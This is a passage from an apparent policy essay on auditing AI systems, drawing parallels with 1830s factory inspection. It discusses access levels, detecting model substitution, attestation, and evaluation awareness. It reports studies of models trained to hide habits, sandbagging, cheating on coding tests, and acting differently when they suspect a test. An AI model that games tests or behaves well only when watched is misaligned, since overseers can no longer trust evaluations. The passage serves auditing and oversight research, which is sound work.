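The electricity meter is a rough guide to what the machines are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that training a large model draws a lot of power steadily. One language model, BLOOM, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and no published study reports how often an inspector would mistake them for AI training. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip load has recognised training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested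 it on an operator trying to disguise the work. Meters built into the chips could count calculations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

An electricity meter shows that work is going on, as lit windows do at a mill, but not whether the work is lawful. A server uses about as much electricity to give unfair advice as fair advice.

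### The developer's office

In California the examiner can find out how the developer works. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors review code, interview key staff, and check that the company runs its safety tests properly. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, incident reports, approval emails and "walkthroughs", in which an auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. The examiner could ask who approved the release of the model that the bank uses, what test results that person had seen, and whether the results came in before or after the decision.

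She would learn little from documents alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff can describe pressures that nobody wrote down. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys at Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf. In those surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

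An inspector could still come away with the wrong impression. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The one she examines may be the best behaved. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a company could finish the work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. By contrast, a mill owner who hid a child for an afternoon had to do it in or near the mill.

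### The bank's office

The office in Leeds is the most like a mill, because people there work with what the machine produces. If the law required a loan officer to review every refusal that the system recommends, the examiner could sit beside him and see a breach as it happened. If he confirmed ninety refusals in an hour, he would have spent an average of forty seconds on each, hardly long enough to open an applicant's file. The examiner could also ask when he last overruled the system, and whether his manager expects an explanation when he does.

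She could also read the bank's instructions to the model, see which customer records the model can search, and find out where complaints go. But an officer who knows she is watching will probably take longer than forty seconds, and the bank can change its instructions the day after she leaves. If the system answers customers directly, there is no officer to watch.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

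After all three visits, the inspector would still not know how the model will answer the next customer. She could open the file of weights with the developer's help, but Llama 3.3, for example, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion of them, and reading one per second would take more than 2,000 years.

The file of weights is long, but it is hard to inspect mainly because no single weight contains a rule about foreign-sounding names. The model produces each piece of a reply by combining the customer's message with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, so the cause of a bias could be spread over millions of weights. The same weights also produce different replies when the bank changes the model's instructions.

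The examiner therefore has to run the model, and what she learns depends on how much of it she can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access and argues that auditors need more than the lowest.

### Outputs only

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs. She can prove that the system gives a certain kind of bad answer by finding one example, but she cannot prove that it never does, because nobody can try everything a customer might type.

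Casper and colleagues note that an inspector's results depend on which questions she thinks to ask. A developer who learns the questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. She also cannot tell whether a safe reply came from the model itself or from a filter that blocked an unsafe one. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because the explanations language models give often do not match how the models reached their answers.

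A developer can remove some of these obstacles without revealing the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classifies access as black-box when the developer switches off the filters, supplies a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, or lets the auditor read the model's written reasoning.

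*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box tests, which work on any kind of system, are easy to repeat, and record what the system does. The paper treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. This makes sense for the bank, where the offence is in the replies. If customers with certain names kept getting worse advice, an examiner should accept that as evidence of bias even if she found no sign of it inside the model.

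### 300,000 clean tests

The number of tests she needs depends on how rare a failure she wants to rule out. If the system fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which all *n* tests would still pass 5% of the time, so she sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

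| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

An inspector needs about 300,000 passed tests in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. Software can send that many questions, but people judging one reply a minute would need 5,000 hours. Even if every reply passed, the system could still fail about 100 times in ten million uses.

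The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the questions customers will ask. Suppose all 300,000 tests are in English, but one customer question in 200 is in Polish. If the system never fails in English but fails on one in every hundred questions in Polish, it will pass every test, and more tests in English would not reveal the fault. Ten million uses would include 50,000 questions in Polish, and the system would fail on 500 of them, five times as many failures as the bound allowed.

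The tests must also be independent. If an inspector rewords thirty questions ten thousand times each, she learns little about how the system would answer a different question. Attackers are harder to account for, because they look for an input that makes the system fail and then use it repeatedly.

Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the examiner can recognise a failure when she sees it. That is reasonable if the system reveals another customer's balance, but not if it gives slightly discouraging advice to only some customers.

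### Output probabilities

A language model writes its reply piece by piece. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software then picks one. A customer sees only the chosen piece. Casper and colleagues class access to the probabilities as "grey-box", meaning that the auditor sees a limited part of the model's workings.

The probabilities help most with questions about tendencies. Suppose the loan adviser must answer "Should I apply?" with yes or no, and it says yes 62% of the time to a customer called Smith and 55% of the time to an otherwise identical customer called Hussain. From the outputs alone, the examiner would need nearly 800 replies for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she can see the probabilities, she needs one query for each name.

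This example is easy because the answer is a single word. Discouraging advice can take thousands of forms, and she would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Even then, she would not know why the name made a difference. Charnock and colleagues agree that probabilities allow more accurate estimates than sampling, but note that an auditor can also use them to work out details of the model's size and design, which developers prefer to keep secret.

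### Weights and internal activity

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and its internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. She can search for failures with software that uses the weights to calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of trying changes at random. This software often finds strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of. She can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

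Another use is to find out what information the model has picked up. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If an auditor's software cannot tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is good evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. The same test would probably be inconclusive for the bank, because the model reads the customer's name, which will leave traces in the internal activity whether or not it affects the advice.

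Casper and colleagues argued that white-box access allows substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Later experiments only partly support this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made up to ten guesses at its habit.

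With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the habit in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All were black-box tools, in which another model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent to use. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

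Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. One model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Its internal activity pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not discover the cheating. The agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

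The successful black-box tools needed more access than an official with an ordinary account at the bank would have. For instance, they let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply or give the model raw text outside the chat format.

It is unclear how well these results apply to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted habits may be easier to find than faults that develop in more diffuse ways. Deliberate concealment can be harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looking for models that hid their abilities judged one of five correctly, and two of five after they were allowed to train the models.

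### Training data and documents

An auditor may also want to know why a fault exists and whether the developer knew about it. To find out, she needs what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code and internal records. If she learns that an unrepresentative group produced the training examples, she knows which biases to test for. She can also learn from the developer's test reports whether it found the fault before release and what it did next.

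Charnock and colleagues describe three degrees of disclosure. A developer could list the topics it left out of the training data, state what proportion of the data deals with dangerous subjects, or let the auditor search the data. It could also answer yes-or-no questions about its internal tests, describe its methods, or hand over the full reports. OpenAI once assured METR, one of the organisations now evaluating its models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Even full reports cannot replace tests, because users may find a way round a safeguard that the developer recorded in good faith.

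Auditors also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with two of the models Anthropic released in 2025. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun tests that went wrong.

### Four levels of assurance

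A company can truthfully say that it has passed an audit whether the auditor spent three weeks sending questions or three years reading its internal messages. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, which tell outsiders how far they can rely on the result:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs, probabilities and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
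| 2, moderate | Months; part of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; all models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
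| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, secure logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for the most capable general-purpose AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company tells her on trust. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would count as level 1 if judged by length alone.

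In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but that, with enough early investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They called both dates uncertain.

The main obstacle at the higher levels is confirming that the company has shown auditors everything. Even a thorough study of ten models gives little assurance if the company has an eleventh that the auditors haven't seen. At level 4, auditors would rely on signed records from the hardware and on logs that nobody can alter without detection. If this requires new kinds of chips, late 2027 looks optimistic, given the estimate that Ansari cites for built-in meters.

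The 1833 Act gave inspectors surprise visits as a basic power, whereas Brundage and colleagues list them only at level 4. A mill inspector might catch the offence itself, but an unannounced visit to an AI company is more useful for checking other evidence, such as whether the machines in the building match the ones in the records.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors deep access to their systems, since an auditor might leak trade secrets or expose information that helps criminals. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

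Security is a more serious worry. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and that notes on how to get past a filter would be useful to anyone who stole them. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Auditors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues add forms of supervised access that other industries use, including escorts, rooms for reading documents, temporary accounts, and records of every file an auditor opens.

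A developer can also limit what remote auditors do. It keeps the weights on its own servers, and the auditor sends programs to run there and receives only the results. The auditor can first write and test the programs on a mock version of the model. This arrangement needs careful design because some results would let the auditor reconstruct part of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the auditor's tests. The trial has so far covered only small systems that are not in public use.

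Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Giving auditors access also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a single point of contact would reduce this burden.

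A developer's supervision can also weaken an audit by revealing what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer cannot watch or influence. They also recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

Publishing evaluators' reports creates a similar conflict. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that begins by reserving the right to redact them, as Anthropic did, has "already lost the game" on safety. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical. But a report that explained how to get past a model's filters would be dangerous to publish in full. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, who could then check what the company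 had removed.

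## Whether the AI system tested is the one in use

An auditor can test the Leeds bank's loan adviser thoroughly and still misinform the bank's customers about it. The system may have changed since her test, some customers may be getting a different model from the one she tested, or the system may respond differently when it detects a test.

### Changes after the test

Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that manual audits cannot keep up with AI systems, because developers revise the systems so often that an assessment may be out of date as soon as it ends. They conclude that software will have to do most of the checking.

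How quickly an audit becomes outdated depends on who runs the model. Customers' software sends requests for a particular model to an internet address called an endpoint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate on every endpoint, about 58% of endpoints would change at least once between annual audits. But the rate varied from more than two a year at one provider to none at OpenAI.

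All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The researchers could not confirm what had happened. Two of the companies they asked would not give details, and two did not reply.

A company can also change a system without changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

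A provider can save money through model substitution, which means serving users a different model, or an altered version, from the one named or tested. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists common forms, such as using a smaller model, doing less reasoning before each reply, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. Another form is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits so that it costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider may also have an innocent motive, such as redirecting requests when its servers are busy. Whatever the motive, an audit of the named model does not cover its replacement.

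The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models in countries where the developers do not sell them, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a tool that identifies models by their replies. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, including two offering GPT-5 that looked like a small open-weight model from another company. In a controlled trial, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so it should have raised less than one false alarm among the 24.

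These figures are weak evidence about official providers, which have more to lose. They would matter to the bank if it bought access through a cheap reseller.

### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

Most models generate text partly at random and will answer the same question differently each time, so an examiner has to compare the whole range of replies rather than single ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to do this that needs only the text of the replies.

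Suppose the bank says it uses a certain open-weight model. The examiner downloads a reference copy and chooses 25 prompts. She collects ten replies to each prompt from her copy and ten from the bank's supplier, all of the same maximum length. She then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same word or word fragment. This gives her three averages:

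- *R*, the agreement between two replies from the reference copy
- *S*, the agreement between two replies from the supplier
- *C*, the agreement between one reply from each

The test statistic, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is *D* = *R* + *S* − 2*C*. If the supplier serves the same model in the same way, a mixed pair should agree about as often as any other pair, so *D* should be close to zero. If *R* is 14 positions out of 50, *S* is 16 and *C* is 12, then *D* is 6.

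She still has to work out whether a *D* of 6 is larger than chance would produce. She pools all 500 replies, splits them at random into two equal piles, and recalculates *D* as if the piles came from different models. She repeats this a thousand times and counts how many shuffles give a *D* of at least 6. If four do, the p-value is 0.004, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about four times in a thousand if the two sources were identical.

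Gao and colleagues detected a median of 77.4% of the changes in models they had altered themselves, using ten replies per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. They counted an endpoint as different only if it also differed from a common and accepted lower-precision version of the weights.

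One provider, Perplexity, failed every test. Its version of the smallest model differed from Meta's original about as much as a different company's model would. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

A failed test shows that the replies differ, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. The provider may have compressed the model or just mishandled a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words.

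### Honest differences and partial substitution

Later studies found that these tests struggle in two common situations: when a provider substitutes only some of the replies, and when the substitute is a compressed version of the original model. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a large model with replies from a compressed version of it. When a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version, the test flagged a substitution about as often as it would by chance. They also trained software to tell compressed models from originals by their writing, and it did no better than chance.

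The other difficulty is that honest providers run the same model with different settings for randomness and repetition, and many add their own instructions. According to *AgentProv* (2026), these instructions cause text-based tests to falsely flag honest providers for substitution. The paper proposes comparing which tools a model selects instead of the text it writes, and this distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. The method would suit the bank's system, which can search customers' accounts, but not a model that only writes text.

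An examiner can avoid false accusations by raising the threshold for an alarm, but then she misses real substitution. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adjusted two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the settings that honest providers use. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that used a substitute model for one reply in ten.

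The company's own method first measures how unlikely the advertised model would be to write each reply. An honest provider's settings shift all the replies in roughly the same way, so the method finds the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch and corrects for it. It then counts the replies that are still very unlikely. Occasional replies from another model should stand out, because the correction does not fit them.

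With 200 requests and a substitute model writing one reply in ten, this method had at least a 69% chance of raising the alarm in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. Detection could depend heavily on the settings. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer, the method detected it 42% of the time with short replies and a fixed randomness setting. With longer replies and the provider's default settings, the method never detected this substitute when it wrote one reply in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of them.

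The examiner also needs the weights of the advertised model to calculate how surprising a reply is. For a closed model she would need the developer's help, and the developer may be the company she is checking.

If a reseller serves a different model from the one it advertises, an inspector may also want to identify the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that first checks for a mismatch and then picks the most likely substitute from a list of candidates. The inspector could use the result to decide whether an earlier audit of that substitute is relevant.

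### Comparing a model with its own past

An examiner does not need a reference copy just to check whether a system has changed since her audit. Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and asked for the first token (a word or word fragment) of the model's reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. For each token, they averaged the logarithm of its probability over 24 hours and compared that with the average for the previous 24. They then averaged the differences across all the tokens.

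The probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the difference was large and far outside the endpoint's usual range. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of further training. It would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at one provider's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues if run equally often.

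This method resembles the numbered seals that nuclear inspectors leave on stored material. An inspector who finds a broken seal doesn't know what happened, but she knows she has to inspect the material again. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach return the probabilities, and a provider can stop returning them at any time. A regulator could require access to them, which would burden the provider much less than handing over its weights.

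### Signatures from the hardware

All these tests infer the model's identity from what it writes. Remote attestation is more direct, because the computer itself produces a signed statement of what software it is running. For a model, it would work in four steps:

1. At the audit, software calculates a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one of them. The auditor publishes it with her findings.
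2. When a server loads the model, a protected part of the hardware calculates the fingerprint of the weights and of the software that runs them.
3. The hardware signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. A customer or inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the auditor's.

The developer never has to reveal the weights. The fingerprint should also cover the bank's instructions and filters, because otherwise the bank could change how the system treats customers without changing the signed statement. The customer's messages also have to go directly to the protected hardware, or the bank could show her a signature from that hardware while using a different machine to answer her.

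Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected mode slowed a fairly small model on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. It reduced tokens per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request, though commercial servers rarely handle only one at a time.

The main obstacles are practical. The provider must own suitable chips and agree to take part, and outsiders must be able to examine the software whose fingerprint they are checking. Everyone must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Song objects that this trust depends on the manufacturer's keys and on the hardware having no flaws, and that the method ties providers to particular chips.

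Experts differ on how close such systems are to being ready. Marino and Lane describe remote attestation as an open problem, whereas *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. They differ partly because Marino and Lane want to verify everything that bears on legal compliance, including training data from outside suppliers, while the workshop's conclusion covers only the model's identity. The report also notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs.

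### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that those weights produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

These proofs used to take too long to be practical. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. A later system took 388 seconds for a language model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

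*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving in 92.5 seconds, on one chip, that a particular model with 32 billion weights processed a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, but it costs only 6.4 cents. At a million such requests a day, proving every reply would cost $64,000, while proving a random thousand would cost $64. If another model had written 1% of the replies, the chance that the sample would miss all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. If it had written only 0.1%, the chance would be 37%. The provider would have to commit to every reply before learning which ones the inspector had chosen.

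The proofs in Solberg's system gradually leak information about the weights, so the system suits open-weight models better than closed ones. It also works only on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to customers. For one model, that version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model. But Solberg reports that each proof covers only one token by default, and that FlashProve also needs a whole-number version of the model.

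Song's system can check a model as providers normally run it by proving a random sample of the steps in the computation, but this gives a weaker guarantee than proving every step. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. Other methods require less computation, but they also check only part of the work. The one in *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion weights.

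An examiner who has the weights could also repeat the computation. She would get exactly the same numbers if she knew the hardware, the software and how many requests the server was processing together.

| Check | What the examiner needs | What she can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | A reference copy | A changed model, if it writes most of the replies | Under $1 a test |
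| Unusual replies (*API-TAIL*) | The weights | Most substitutes that write one reply in ten | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes on one chip |
| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Probabilities from the provider | Small changes, but not their cause | $0.14 a year |
| Remote attestation (Cai and colleagues) | Suitable chips; the provider's cooperation | Different weights or software | About 3% of a busy server's output |
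| Cryptographic proof (Solberg) | A whole-number model; the provider's cooperation | Any departure from the committed model in a proved reply | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens |

None of these checks shows that a model behaves well. If the bank's loan adviser is biased, attestation proves only that every customer is getting the same biased adviser. Zhang and colleagues also found three endpoints that passed their identity check for a Google model but scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. They suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

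### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling nearly half a million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. When readings such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure matched the laboratory procedure, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

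Checking that the cars tested in the laboratory matched those in the showroom would not have helped, because both had the same engines and software. The cars could detect the conditions under which the agency tested them.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it. The results did not show why, and regulators needed more than a year of further tests and questions to get an admission from Volkswagen. But they had measurements to question the company about, and they could refuse to approve the next year's models.

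### Evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise tests. A language model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it, because it is trained on a vast amount of text and test questions often differ from what real users write. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and human volunteers scored 92%. Models did better on tasks where an AI agent used tools than on ordinary conversations.

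OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found in 2025 that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. They trained two of OpenAI's models not to act covertly against their instructions. In one model, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The trained models also referred more often in their written reasoning to being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often if they thought they were being tested and more often if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

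Developers report the same problem in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. In early 2026 Apollo Research tested a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no clear case of serious misconduct. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

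The 13% counts only cases in which the model said it suspected a test, so the true figure could be higher. But a model may mention a test without behaving differently because of it.

The effect also depends on the fault. If the loan adviser gives wrong answers in Polish because its training data had too little Polish, it will give them in a test too. Test results are least trustworthy where a model can easily behave better for a while, for example by following a rule it would otherwise ignore. For such faults, an examiner should treat a good result as the best the system can do, not as a forecast of what customers will get.

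### Warnings at the mill

Mill owners relied on people to warn them of an inspector. The 1833 Act implied that inspectors would announce some visits, since it made the next announced visit a deadline for complaints. News of other visits spread from mill to mill. Horner believed this gave people time to hide children, and that an owner with a lookout could clear out the workers before an inspector got in.

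This evidence comes mostly from inspectors, who had reason to blame warnings for the offences they missed, and it does not show how common such warnings were.

A few minutes' warning helped a factory owner only with offences he could stop in that time. He could send a child home or shut down the engine, but he could not fence a row of overhead shafts or obtain a missing age certificate. Similarly, the bank's staff could rewrite the system's instructions while the examiner was signing in at reception, but the developer would need much longer to retrain the model. Attestation or probability tracking could reveal a last-minute change of instructions if it had started before the examiner arrived.

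The mill's machinery ran the same way whether or not anyone was watching, so an inspector who got past the lookout could trust what he saw. Even if an examiner surprises everyone at an AI company, the model may recognise her questions as a test and behave differently.

### Surprise, real questions and live replies

Unannounced tests are still worthwhile because the company can't prepare for them. The European Commission loses this advantage when it evaluates a general-purpose model, because it has to send the developer a request with a deadline. National authorities can buy access under a false name, which gives the company no warning. But their questions also have to look like those of ordinary customers. If a hundred new accounts all ask the same neatly worded question about a loan, the model may respond as if it were being tested, and the bank's staff may notice too.

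Questions from real customers are harder for the system to recognise as a test. An examiner could take several thousand past enquiries, remove the personal details, change the surnames, and put them to the system again otherwise unchanged. This is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. It also makes the tests more representative, so that questions in Polish, for example, appear about as often as they do in practice. The method works less well for an AI agent that acts on a customer's account, because the examiner has to build a false account, and its details may reveal that it is a test. Past questions also do not cover dangerous situations that have not yet come up.

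Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did. That requires white-box access, and it changes the model, so the examiner is no longer testing exactly what customers use. The method is better for estimating how much that awareness distorted a test result than for replacing the test.

The most robust check is to examine replies that the system has already given to real customers. These replies show how the model behaves in real use, provided it responded as it would to a real customer. If it responded to some conversations as if they were tests and behaved better, customers still received the better replies. The check also doesn't need to be a surprise, because the company cannot improve advice it has already given, although it could try to alter the records.

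Checking live replies has two disadvantages. The examiner sees a fault only after it has affected someone, which is acceptable for a poorly worded letter about a loan but not for an agent that can empty an account. She also cannot arrange for two customers to differ only in surname, so she needs many more cases to separate the effect of the name from that of income or debt. She therefore still needs tests before release, and she should compare their results with the live replies, which is possible only if somebody has kept them. If the system refuses improper requests 99% of the time in tests but only 90% of the time when customers make similar requests, she has found the same kind of gap as the researchers in West Virginia.

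## Registers, logs and witnesses

A factory inspector with 750 mills to cover could spend only a few hours a year in each. To learn what happened the rest of the time, he relied on the owner's records and whatever the workers would tell him. An examiner of AI systems can use logs, which may be far more detailed than any mill's register, but somebody still has to keep them honestly and read them.

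### The register, the voucher and the notice on the wall

Section 18 of the *Factories Act 1833* required factory owners to keep their own registers of the children's hours. An owner who overworked children could have his clerk enter the same lawful hours every day. To disprove an entry, the inspector had to catch a child working outside her recorded hours, and a false relay could defeat even that check.

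Parliament was harder on forged certificates than on false registers. Under section 28, anyone who forged a certificate or knowingly used a false one could spend two months in a house of correction. The section does not mention registers, so an owner who ordered false entries probably risked only the ordinary fine of up to £20.

The weekly school voucher was harder to falsify because a schoolmaster wrote it. Inspectors could order the school and the mill to keep a register of the vouchers. If the school recorded a girl in class at eleven o'clock and the mill recorded her at a machine at the same time, one of the records was wrong.

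Some schoolmasters were unreliable witnesses because they taught in schools that belonged to the mill, and others because they could barely write. Karl Marx, who drew heavily on the inspectors' reports for *Capital*, notes that before 1844 teachers quite often signed the vouchers with a cross. The 1844 Act made them fill in the figures by hand and sign their full names. The inspectors could also reject bad teachers, and Martin describes Leonard Horner as ruthless in doing so.

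Section 27 required owners to hang a summary of the Act, signed by the master, manager or overseer, where workers could see it. Workers who read it could tell whether their hours were illegal, and an owner could hardly plead ignorance after signing it. But the summary was in legal language. In 1850 Horner proposed rewriting it in words workers would immediately understand, including only the clauses that applied to each mill and printing the crucial ones in larger type. The government's law officers refused. A Royal Commission recommended something similar in 1876.

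Even honest records took a long time to process. In January 1839 Horner reported that the Commons had ordered figures on the workers and engines in every factory. A Mr Wood had already spent more than a month examining, copying and sorting the answers from Horner's district, and needed nearly as long again.

### Workers as witnesses

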